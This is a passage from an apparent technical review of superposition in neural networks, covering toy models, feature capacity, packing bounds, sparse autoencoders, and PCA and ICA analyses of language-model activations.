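Two quantities compete in the loss. Storing another feature removes the error of ignoring it, which Elhage and colleagues call the feature benefit, but adds interference with the features already there. The balance depends on how many features are active at once. With 20 features, each active 1 per cent of the time, no feature is active on 82 per cent of inputs, one is active on 16.5 per cent, and two or more are active on only 1.7 per cent. The inputs with one active feature therefore matter most. If the active feature has the value 1, summing the loss over the possible choices of that feature gives

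Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)².

The first sum is the error on the active feature, and the second is the false signal on all the others. If two directions have a negative inner product, the ReLU sets the false signal to zero, so the overlap adds no error on these inputs, which is why opposed pairs appear first. In a network without the ReLU, the second sum contains (wᵢ·wⱼ)² instead, and a negative overlap adds as much error as a positive one of the same size.

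A pentagon has positive overlaps as well. When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. The ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero. To bring the two readouts of 0.309 to zero as well, the network can lengthen every direction until its squared length is 1.447 and set every bias to −0.447. The active feature then reads 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, and its neighbours read 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. But if the feature's value is 0.5, the readout is only 0.28, and any value below 0.309 reads as zero. The trained pentagons are a compromise, with slightly negative biases and directions slightly longer than 1.

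For the opposed pair from the previous section, h = f₁ − f₂, a ReLU readout explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout explains half at any p. Making the features rarer doesn't help the linear readout, because the signal and the interference shrink together. The covariance of f₁ and h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so their ratio is always 1/2. The two readouts are equally good at p = 1/3, and the ReLU readout is better when p is smaller.

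Sharing becomes worthwhile at the same point. A layer that stores f₁ alone and always guesses the average value of f₂ has an error of p(1 − p). The opposed pair has an error of 2p², which is smaller when p is below 1/3. If the second feature is only I times as important as the first (I ≤ 1), the condition becomes p < I/(1 + 2I). For I = 0.1, the features must be active less than 8.3 per cent of the time for sharing to be worthwhile.

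At the threshold the two error curves cross, so the better arrangement switches abruptly from W = [1, 0] to W = [1, −1]. Elhage and colleagues found similarly sharp borders, which they call phase changes, when they trained two-feature networks over a range of sparsities and relative importances. Their theoretical diagram compares only a few candidate arrangements, which makes the borders look somewhat sharper than they are. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found that in one of the transitions the weights change gradually with sparsity. He also found an arrangement that the diagram omits. When both features are important and often active, both weights can be close to 1/√2, so that the layer stores roughly the sum of the two features. Redwood's researchers found that the diagrams look quite different with other activation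 functions.

Most of this evidence comes from training runs, which may not reach the lowest possible loss. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error for power activation functions. The bounds are tight when the features are very sparse.

### Fractions of a dimension

How much of the layer does each feature use? Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

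Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes j = i. A feature perpendicular to all others has capacity 1, and overlaps reduce it. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name of dimensionality. They trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity, and found that the capacities clustered at a few fractions, each belonging to a regular shape.

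| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The capacities add up to at most m, for a reason Fred Zhang of UC Berkeley gave in another comment on the paper. For any direction x, feature i contributes a share (wᵢ·x)² / Σⱼ (wⱼ·x)² of the total squared dot product with x. The largest value of this share over all x is the feature's leverage score. Setting x = wᵢ gives Cᵢ, so no capacity exceeds its feature's leverage score. The leverage scores add up to the rank of W, which is at most m.

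The total reaches m only if x = wᵢ is the best choice for every feature, which requires every wᵢ to be an eigenvector of WWᵀ. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features separate into groups that do not interfere with each other. Scherlis and colleagues prove that every arrangement that uses its full capacity has this block structure. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that trained toy models come close to full capacity, and proves that at full capacity the features within each eigenspace form a tight frame, as the pentagon does.

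A rotation can separate blocks of features that lie in perpendicular subspaces. If a layer consists of a pentagon and several opposed pairs arranged this way, a rotation can assign two coordinates to the pentagon and one to each pair. It cannot separate the five features within the pentagon, but a researcher could then study them without interference from the rest of the layer.

The same capacity measure explains why some features get a whole dimension and others get none. Suppose that giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss. At the optimum, a little more capacity must then reduce the loss equally for all features that share dimensions, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a whole dimension if its reduction is still above this common level at capacity 1, and none if its reduction is below that level even at capacity 0.

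Scherlis and colleagues calculate the optimal allocation of dimensions to features for a network that estimates a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Sharing dimensions is optimal only if the features' kurtosis κ exceeds 3, the Gaussian value. Features then share dimensions if their importance vᵢ is between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, a cut-off that depends on the layer's width. Sparsity raises kurtosis. For example, a feature that is nonzero with probability p, and then takes two opposite values equally often, has kurtosis 1/p. If such features are active 5 per cent of the time, κ is 20, and those with importance between about λ/10 and λ share dimensions.

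In this quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions form one large block instead of the small polygons and polyhedra of the ReLU model. The shapes therefore depend on the architecture, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that they were partly specific to the toy model. Some ReLU toy models don't produce them either. In one setting of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, many features shared the dimensions diffusely. The capacities alone were not enough to show this. But the directions had a mean squared length of 1.40, so the network had not dropped the features, and the reconstruction loss was low.

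### Correlated features and a hidden ReLU

Real features are not independent, and their correlations change how a layer arranges them. When Elhage and colleagues made some features always occur together, training placed those features in perpendicular directions if there was room. With less room, it placed them side by side, and with even less, it stored only their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. In a larger network with two sets of co-occurring features, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular even though the layer as a whole had more features than dimensions. If this also holds in real networks, a rotation chosen for one kind of input might separate the features that matter for that input, although no rotation works for all inputs.

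Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training procedures use, also affects how features are arranged. Prieto and colleagues explain that filtering interference with a ReLU requires every stored feature to have a direction of length about 1, so the sum of the squared weights grows with the number of features. Arrangements in which correlated features reinforce one another do not require this.

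Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wf), gives the toy model a privileged basis. With ten features and five neurons, training at low sparsity produced neurons that each represented a single feature, and as sparsity rose, more neurons represented several features. Both kinds of neuron could occur in one network. The evidence from this version is weaker, because the hidden ReLU does nothing useful in a network that only copies its input. When the researchers allowed biases in the hidden layer, training made them positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing.

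### Three directions in a plane

The triangle shows how much depends on the decoder. With three unit directions at 120 degrees and nonnegative features, the readouts along the feature directions are

rᵢ = fᵢ − ½(the sum of the other two).

If one feature is active with value t, the readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU recovers the input exactly. If two features are active, each with value 1, the readouts are ½, ½ and −1. The ReLU then outputs half the true values, although the activations still determine the input. A decoder that subtracts the smallest readout from all three and multiplies the results by 2/3 gives the correct values of 1, 1 and 0. This works whenever at least one of the features is zero, but it requires comparing the readouts with each other, which a ReLU applied to each one separately can't do.

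If all three features have the same value t, their directions cancel, as they did for the three colours, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features. Shi and colleagues note that the error grows without limit as t increases. A layer with more features than dimensions has to lose some combination of values. For equally important sparse features, Elhage and colleagues argue that it is best to lose the combination in which all the values are equal, because sparse inputs resemble it least.

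### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

The number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with m. Garg and colleagues give the standard proof, which uses random directions. Let every entry of every direction be 1/√m or −1/√m, chosen by a coin toss, so that all directions have length 1. The inner product of two directions is then the average of m random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far such averages stray from zero, it exceeds μ in size with probability at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). There are fewer than d²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is less than d² exp(−mμ²/2). As long as this is no more than 1, some choice of signs keeps every overlap within μ. This allows

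d = exp(mμ²/4)

directions. With 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives about 28,000 directions with overlaps of at most 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with overlaps of at most 0.2.

Even if every pair of directions overlaps only slightly, it may still be impossible to tell which features produced a sum of many directions. The regular simplex extends the triangle to any number of dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions it has 1,001 directions, and every pair has an inner product of −0.001. But the directions sum to zero, so an input with all the features equally active gives the same activations as an input with none.

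Interference can also build up when only a small fraction of the features are active. If ten features are active with value 1 and each overlaps a given readout by 0.1 with the same sign, they produce a false signal as large as the true signal of an active feature. Usually the overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel. For k active features with random directions in m dimensions, a typical overlap is 1/√m and a typical total is √(k/m), which is about 0.05 for ten active features and 4,096 dimensions. With 1,000 active features it is about 0.5. A readout with this much noise can barely distinguish an active feature from an inactive one, let alone measure its value precisely.

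In the toy model, adding features increases the number active at once. If each of the d features is active with probability p, about k = pd are active on a typical input. Elhage and colleagues show that the required width is at least proportional to dp log(1/p). For a fixed p, the number of features a layer can hold therefore grows only in proportion to its width, though the ratio of features to width can be higher when features are rarer. A layer can hold exponentially many features only if the number active at once stays small as the total grows.

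### The width that each decoder needs

The three guarantees below assume that the decoder is given the feature directions. Finding those directions from a network's activations is a separate problem.

| Decoder | Guarantee | Sufficient width | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed linear map | Error below ε for every feature on every allowed input | About k² log d, divided by ε² | At most k active features, with values between −1 and 1, and well-chosen directions |
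| The same, with random directions | Error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for any one set of k active features | (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ) | Feature values within the same limits and independent of the directions; no noise |
| Sparse optimisation | Exact recovery of every allowed input | About k log(d/k) | At most k active features, suitable directions and no noise |

The first row follows from the packing result. If every overlap is at most ε/k, then k active features produce a total interference of at most ε. Substituting μ = ε/k into the formula for random directions gives a width proportional to k² log d/ε². Garg and colleagues also prove that no linear scheme can do much better. For a fixed error and enough features, the width must be at least proportional to (k²/log k) log(d/k).

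The proof extends the previous section's argument that VᵀW has rank at most m. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. Applying this to every sufficiently large subset of features yields so many interfering pairs that at least one probe must have large overlaps with 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so activating those k features together makes the error exceed ε.

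Feature directions need not be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ, a* and b*, store feature i along cᵢ + λa*, and read it with the probe cᵢ + λb*. With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, so they all point much the same way. The linear readout still works in a sufficiently wide layer because every probe is nearly perpendicular to the shared part a*. The angles between feature directions are therefore a poor test of whether a later layer can read the features, unless the directions and probes are known to have lengths close to 1.

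A bias and a ReLU do not change the worst-case width much either, at least for features that are either on or off. Suppose the output for a feature is positive exactly when the feature is on. Since a ReLU never reverses the order of its inputs, every input with the feature must give a larger weighted sum than every input without it. A threshold on the weighted sum would then work just as well, and the lower bound applies to thresholds too. The ReLU can still work well on average, as it does for the opposed pair. It fails there whenever both features are active, which rules out a guarantee for k = 2 but adds only p² to each feature's average error.

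Guarantees for every possible input may be stricter than a network needs. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of active features before drawing the directions at random, which gives the second row of the table. For 100,000 features with 10 active, an error limit of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the formula gives a width of about 1,350. Making random directions work for every set of 10 features, by keeping all overlaps below 0.05, takes about 22,000 dimensions. With 100 active features, the two widths are about 13,500 and 2.2 million, and the second is pointless because 100,000 dimensions would give each feature its own axis. A layer with the smaller width probably has some sets of active features that its linear readout gets wrong, and the theorem doesn't rule out a real text activating one of them.

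Sparse optimisation avoids the k² by fitting all the feature values together. The method comes from compressed sensing, a field of signal processing that recovers sparse signals from few measurements. Among all lists of feature values f′ with Wf′ = h, the decoder chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. If only feature 2 of the pentagon is active, with value 1, a linear readout gives 1 for that feature but also 0.309 for each of its two neighbours. The optimisation gives 1 for feature 2 and exactly 0 for the rest, because any other combination that produces the same activations has a larger total. However, the pentagon has too few dimensions for two active features. When features 2 and 5 both have value 1, the optimisation returns 0.618 for feature 1 alone, since that produces the same activations with a smaller total.

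In general, the method needs the restricted isometry property, which is a condition on whole groups of directions. In one sufficient version, which Vompa cites from Emmanuel Candès, W changes the squared length of any vector with at most 2k nonzero entries by less than about 41 per cent. Suitable random matrices satisfy this with high probability when the layer width is proportional to k log(d/k). With bounded noise, recovery is approximate but stable.

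A layer could save still more space by abandoning the linear format. For example, it could store the k largest feature values and their positions in the list of features, which takes a number of entries proportional to k. But a small error in a stored position would point to an unrelated feature, whereas a small error in a sum of directions changes the readouts only slightly. Vompa also notes that such discontinuous codes are hard to learn by gradient descent.

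One layer of a network can take weighted sums and apply a ReLU, but sparse optimisation normally takes many rounds of estimating the features, comparing the result with the activations and correcting the estimate. A network could spread these rounds over several layers. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out an iterative method of this kind, but says it is unknown how much language models use it.

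## Whether trained models hold more features than dimensions

The counting argument against rotations applies only to layers that hold more features than dimensions. Researchers choose both numbers in a toy model, but in a trained model they know only the number of dimensions and have to infer the number of features.

### Token vectors

The easiest things to count are at the input and output of a language model, where it has a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports 50,257 of these vectors in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and 256,000 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 of its token vectors are linearly independent, and the rest are linear combinations of those. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical widths of 768 to 8,192 dimensions. A model with 8,192 dimensions and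 Gemma's vocabulary would still have about 31 token vectors per dimension.

If each token's identity counts as a feature, such as "the current token is *cat*", then the input layer has far more features than dimensions, and no linear map recovers them all exactly. But this is the easiest case of features sharing dimensions, because exactly one of them is active at a time. If the token vectors have equal length and different directions, each has a larger inner product with itself than with any other, so a readout with a suitable threshold identifies the token. With exact arithmetic, even two dimensions would be enough.

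Token vectors may also outnumber the properties they represent. Sixteen on-off features, each with its own axis, have 65,536 combinations, more than GPT-2 has tokens. A model could in principle build its whole vocabulary from a few hundred shared properties such as "animal", "plural" and "capitalised", and a rotation could then separate these properties. Guha finds that "cat", "Cat" and "cats" have similar vectors, and speculates that "cat" and "dog" both point partly along a common direction for animals.

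The case for counting tokens separately is stronger at the output. The model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its final activation vector with that token's output vector. It must be able to favour any token over the rest, but all 50,257 scores in GPT-2 Small depend on the same 768 numbers, so the model cannot set them independently. This argument does not extend to the middle layers, where a layer might hold only a few properties of the text or many more than there are tokens.

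Guha also measured the angles between token vectors in dozens of open models, scoring each model by the average cosine between two tokens plus two standard deviations. One group, mostly wider models, scored below 0.1, and the other scored above 0.2. The higher scores do not establish Guha's conclusion that these models do not use superposition for their token vectors. The vectors are linearly dependent whatever the angles between them, and large cosines need not prevent a readout, because the readout can use different vectors from the ones that store the features.

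For Llama 2 7B, which has 32,000 tokens, 4,096 dimensions and a score of 0.0645, Guha estimates that about 40 million directions would fit. This is an upper limit on what the space could hold and gives little evidence of how many features the model has learned. The estimate is also very sensitive to the score. At a width of 8,192, raising the permitted overlap from 0.05 to 0.09 multiplies it by more than 800,000. Guha argues that training must have packed the token vectors unusually well, since only about 277 random directions would keep every overlap below 0.0645. But some pairs of tokens exceed the score, whereas the estimate of 277 requires every pair to stay below it. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.03, however many there were.

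### Loss and the width of a model

Superposition might also be detectable in how well whole models perform. A language model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting the next token, falls predictably as the model grows. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that overlapping features explain part of this pattern. They trained toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues, but with some features more frequent than others, and used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Ordinary weight decay kept superposition low, while a reversed version, which pushed every feature direction towards length 1, made the network store all the features.

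With little superposition, the network stored roughly the m most frequent features and its loss came from the ones it left out, so how fast the loss fell with width depended on how the frequencies were distributed. With strong superposition, the loss came from overlaps between features. When features far outnumber dimensions, their average squared overlap cannot be much below 1/m. The more frequent features came close to this limit, so the loss fell roughly as 1/m. In models with 10,240 features, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three quite different frequency distributions, although the loss fell faster when a few features were much more frequent than the rest.

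The researchers then turned to four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as the features and took the rows of the output matrix, one per token, as their directions. The average squared cosine between rows fell roughly as 1/m, but the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. For the loss, they fitted

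L = C/m^a + a constant,

with a separate constant for each combination of model family and test dataset. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. A similar estimate from published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models was 0.88 ± 0.06.

This counts against the idea that a model gives each of its most frequent tokens a dimension and ignores the rest. A token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. For a vocabulary of 50,257, the toy model without superposition therefore predicts that doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 removes about 17 per cent of the loss that depends on width. With an exponent of 0.91, the same doubling removes 47 per cent.

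It is much weaker evidence that overlaps cause the loss. Random directions also have an average squared cosine of 1/m, so an untrained output matrix would show the same trend. Wider models in these families are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues must assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. They also cite other theories that predict 1/m. In one, many parts of a network perform the same task with independent noise, and averaging over more parts reduces the error. That theory applies mainly to networks with capacity to spare. As Shi and colleagues point out, the overlap measurements cover only the output matrix. A direct test would change the overlaps while holding width, depth and data fixed, and check whether the loss changed by the predicted amount. Liu and colleagues varied superposition at fixed width in their toy models but not in language models.

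### Counting features inside a layer

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to count features in the middle layers. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a long list of directions, called a dictionary. If pᵢ is entry i's share of the total activation over many inputs, the effective number of features is

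F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

F is 100 if a hundred entries are used equally, but close to 1 if one entry accounts for nearly all the activation. The researchers treat an F greater than the number of neurons as a sign of superposition.

In toy models with 20 features and 5 neurons, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with one computed from the true feature directions. Not every network shows superposition by this measure. Small transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences had about 12 and 10 effective features, respectively. When the researchers compressed these networks into fewer dimensions than that, performance collapsed and F never rose above the number of dimensions. They attribute this to the tasks using most of their features on every input, which would make interference constant.

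Pythia-70M, a small language model, gave very different results. For an early feed-forward layer, the paper's text gives 5,600 effective features out of 21,000 active dictionary entries, while a caption gives 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. Both figures far exceed the layer's width. But the count depends on the dictionary. In a test network with 64 hidden neurons, the count kept rising as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was weak, because the autoencoder split features into ever finer parts. It levelled off only when the penalty was strong enough. Bereska and colleagues therefore trust comparisons between networks more than absolute counts.

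Even a stable count can overstate how many features a layer represents. Suppose two neurons represent a compass bearing as a point on a circle. A dictionary with 100 directions spaced evenly around the circle could rebuild any bearing from one or two entries, so F would be close to 100 even though the layer represents a single angle.

The answer may also depend on the architecture. In a mixture of experts, a design common in current language models, a router sends each input to a few of many small subnetworks. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) compared toy versions of this design with an ordinary network, each with 20 hidden dimensions in total for 100 features. The ordinary network stored more than one feature per dimension. The mixtures of experts tended to store about one, and their loss was somewhat higher. In language models, however,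 the experts usually replace only the feed-forward layers, and all of them read from and write to the same residual stream. We therefore can't infer from the toy result how many features the stream holds.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Many researchers came to believe in superposition because so many neurons are polysemantic. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model, the explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of them. A layer with more features than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but a layer with more dimensions than features can have them too, as in the example of the rotated French and cooking features.

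Chance can have the same effect, as Lecomte and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). They trained a variant of the toy model with at least as many neurons as features, a penalty on hidden activations, and only one feature active on each input. The penalty favours storing each feature in a single neuron, usually the one that had the largest weight for it at random initialisation. In a network with m neurons, the probability that two given features have their largest initial weights on the same neuron is 1/m. Half the time those two weights have opposite signs, so the output ReLU can separate the features and nothing in training pushes either one to another neuron. With d features there are about d²/2 pairs, so about d²/(4m) neurons should end up with two features. For 256 features, that is 64 neurons in a network of 256, or 4 in a network of 4,096. The trained networks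 roughly followed this formula.

The effect would probably be weaker if features sometimes occurred together, because opposed features would then cancel and training would tend to separate them. Still, the experiment shows that spare dimensions do not guarantee a rotation that recovers every feature. Two features on opposite halves of an axis stay on one line under every rotation, even if thousands of other neurons are unused.

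Other neurons mix their inputs because the computation calls for it. A ReLU layer cannot multiply two numbers directly, but it can approximate a square with straight segments and use

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. Some neurons then depend on x + y and the rest on x − y, so a researcher who varied x and y separately would find that every neuron responds to both, even though there are only two quantities and no superposition. One could equally say that the layer's features are x + y and x − y, and that the researcher was looking for the wrong ones.

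Some apparent polysemanticity comes from the way researchers label the inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron's activating inputs may share a word form. A neuron that detects the word "bank" seems to represent two concepts if researchers sort its texts into rivers and finance. The opposite mistake is also possible. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Bolukbasi and others in which the texts that most activated random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for real neurons.

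Polysemanticity can rise while superposition falls. Dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, tends to make a network spread each feature over several neurons, which makes the neurons more polysemantic. But Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced their effective feature count by up to half, perhaps because the extra copies left less room for other features. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

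### Dictionaries with millions of entries

Anthropic's researchers extracted millions of interpretable dictionary entries from Claude 3 Sonnet, which has far fewer dimensions, and Guha also cites this as direct evidence of superposition. But researchers choose a dictionary's size before they train it, and an autoencoder can use more entries than dimensions even when the features are perpendicular.

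Take the layer in which French and cooking each have their own axis, and suppose many texts are French recipes, with activations (1, 1). A dictionary with one entry per feature rebuilds this vector from two entries, each with value 1. A third entry of length 1 along the diagonal can rebuild it alone, with value 1.41. Many sparse autoencoders penalize the sum of the values, and adding the diagonal entry to the dictionary reduces that sum from 2 to 1.41. So an autoencoder with room for three entries may well learn all three, although the layer has only two features in two dimensions.

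The entries' effects on the model are better evidence than the number of entries. Strengthening the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge changed the model's behaviour predictably, so later layers respond to that direction. To show that features outnumber dimensions, researchers would need to find similar evidence for more entries than the layer has dimensions, and rule out that the entries are mixtures or subdivisions of a smaller set of features.

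### Accounts without sparse linear features

The network may not represent its inputs as sums of sparse features at all. A network that had memorised 65,536 unrelated items could give each item its own arbitrary binary code across sixteen neurons. Each neuron would then be on for half of the items, and no short description would fit any neuron or, in general, any rotated axis. Theorists use codes like this to prove how much a small network can store, but their constructions often need extremely large or small weights, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce.

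A network could also use a nonlinear code, in which the meaning of an activation vector depends on its length as well as its direction. In a linear code, where h = Wf, doubling h doubles every feature value and leaves the same features active. Researchers at the company Conjecture found that scaling one layer's activations in the image classifier InceptionV1 changed the meaning of the representations in later layers. This may point to a nonlinear code, but thresholds in the later layers could cause such changes even if the scaled layer used a linear one. The success of linear probes and of steering models along chosen directions suggests that much of the information is encoded linearly, but doesn't show that all of it is. Some features seem to need several dimensions each.

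A neuron that seems to represent several unrelated concepts may represent a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might find a neuron that becomes more active when a gas is heated and when two gases mix, and record it as polysemantic, although it tracks entropy. If many neurons are like this, a layer may have fewer features than it seems to, and a researcher could find the right rotation but reject it because the axes made no sense to them.

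### A test that would decide

The most direct evidence would be a packing degree above 1, meaning that a single decoder recovers more overlapping features than the layer has dimensions. For the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, that requires at least 769 features. They must also vary independently enough for their covariance matrix to have rank above 768. Otherwise they could all fit in 768 dimensions, just as the three language shares fit in a plane.

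The decoder also needs a nonlinear step, such as a threshold or a ReLU. For uncorrelated features, the error bound from the rank argument implies that the shares of variance explained by linear readouts add up to at most m, the number of dimensions. With 7,680 such features in 768 dimensions, linear probes could explain on average at most 10 per cent of a feature's variance, even if the network stored all the features well.

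Finding more than m readable properties would still not show that the network uses them. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that, for sparse inputs, suitable random one-layer networks make every pairwise AND of their inputs approximately readable. With 1,000 inputs, there are 499,500 such pairs. Researchers would need to run the same decoder on an untrained network, then alter the features one at a time in the trained network to see whether each change affects later layers. None of the studies above reports a count checked this way for a middle layer of a language model.

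Further experiments could separate the rival accounts, because they make different predictions.

| Account | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Superposition | Adding one feature to the activations disturbs linear readouts of the features whose directions overlap with it |
| Rotated perpendicular features | Some rotation gives each feature its own coordinate, and adding one leaves the others unchanged |
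| Chance at initialisation | Retraining from new random weights changes which features share a neuron, even though other neurons are idle |
| Arbitrary binary code | Changing one value in the code turns a stored item into an unrelated one |
| Nonlinear code | Scaling the activations changes which features are present, beyond what later thresholds explain |
| Unrecognised concept | One rule predicts the neuron's activation on inputs that had seemed unrelated |

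More than one of these accounts may be true of the same layer. A rotation might then recover some of its features cleanly while others still share coordinates.

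## What rotations recover in trained language models

Some researchers try to separate features, or groups of features, by choosing new axes based on the statistics of the activations. Others look for subspaces that each carry one variable of the model's computation.

### Axes of greatest variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts by subtracting the average activation vector. Its first axis is the direction in which the activations vary most, its second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on up to m axes. These axes are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and using them as the new coordinate axes is a rotation. The first k principal axes explain at least as much variance as any other k fixed perpendicular axes.

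Variance is a poor guide to features, though. Suppose French and cooking each have their own neuron, with equal variances σ² and covariance c. If c is not zero, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. So if the features are even slightly correlated, PCA returns their sum and difference, although the neurons had already separated them. If c is zero, all directions have the same variance and the axes depend on chance, as with the pentagon. PCA finds perpendicular features reliably only if they are uncorrelated and differ in variance.

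In language models, the first principal axis often reflects a handful of tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this axis held between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Early feed-forward layers cause this by writing a few enormous values at a few token positions, and these values draw the attention of later layers to those tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position of each text reduced the axis's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent.

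### Axes that look least Gaussian

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses more than the covariance of the activations. It first whitens the activations so that they have the same variance in every direction, then rotates them so that the individual coordinates are as far from Gaussian as possible.

The reason for this goal is that mixtures look more Gaussian than their ingredients. Take two independent features s₁ and s₂, each with variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ (kurtosis minus the Gaussian value of 3). An axis at angle θ to the first feature has the coordinate s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, whose excess kurtosis is

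κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

If two independent features have equal variance and excess kurtosis κ, the excess kurtosis along an axis in their plane is κ when the axis lies along either feature and falls to κ/2 at 45 degrees. For features that are active 5 per cent of the time and then take two opposite values equally often, it falls from 17 to 8.5. An equal mixture of n such features has an excess kurtosis of only κ/n. The correct axes can therefore be identified by their higher kurtosis even when the features have equal variances, whereas PCA cannot identify them in that case.

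Whitening also lets ICA separate features whose directions aren't perpendicular. Suppose there are as many features as dimensions, and the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, so the activations have covariance WWᵀ. Whitening multiplies the activations by a matrix K chosen so that K(WWᵀ)Kᵀ = (KW)(KW)ᵀ is the identity. KW is therefore orthogonal, which means the whitened feature directions are perpendicular and a rotation Q can line them up with the axes. In the original space, the whole procedure applies QK, a general invertible matrix that can stretch as well as rotate. ICA can therefore separate the two directions at 60 degrees, which no rotation of that plane can do, but it still returns at most m components.

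### Can people interpret the axes?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared directions in the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M. They took 150 directions each from the original coordinates, random directions, PCA, ICA and a sparse autoencoder with twice as many entries as dimensions. For each direction, GPT-4 read text fragments that strongly activated it and wrote a short explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the activations on other fragments, half of them strongly activating and half random. The direction's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

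The sparse autoencoder scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. ICA scored highest among the alternatives and matched the autoencoder in layer 4. In the final layer, the autoencoder had almost no advantage. The original coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions.

These results are little evidence of whether the layer has more features than dimensions. Autoencoders with fewer entries than the layer has dimensions also scored higher than the alternatives, so the advantage can't have come from having more directions than dimensions. ICA also used less data than the other methods, about 4 million activation vectors, because it converged slowly.

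Liu and Han argue that ICA may have done badly in such comparisons because standard software fits it poorly to language models. FastICA, the usual algorithm, adjusts the components repeatedly until none of them is still changing. Given a million activation vectors from each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, it reached that point in only 2 layers. Dividing every activation vector by its length raised the number to 8, because unusually long vectors no longer dominated the fit. Accepting a layer once 95 per cent of its components had settled raised it to 10. For the remaining layers, Liu and Han halved the number of components until the fit succeeded. They did not rerun the 2023 comparison with these changes, so it is unknown how much a better fit would have raised ICA's scores there.

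Dividing an activation vector by its length discards the length. The divisor differs from one input to the next, so the division is not a change of basis, but the limit of m components still applies.

To see whether the components meant anything, experts examined 50 randomly chosen components from each of three models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They labelled 127 of the 150 with high confidence. One GPT-2 component, labelled "after", scored −22.4 on that word in a sentence about playing outside after homework. Replacing the word with "when" changed the score to −1.0. Other components responded to legal citations, video-game talk or a number that increases with each repetition. A second expert wrote new test sentences for each of the 127 labels and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

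The method also breaks down the words in the classic example of word arithmetic. Among Qwen's token vectors, "king" and "queen" both score highly on a component labelled "Royal". "Queen" also scores highly on one labelled "Woman, Female", but the top components for "king" include one for the letter K and none that is specifically male. The single "gender direction" in the textbook example is therefore a simplification, at least in this basis.

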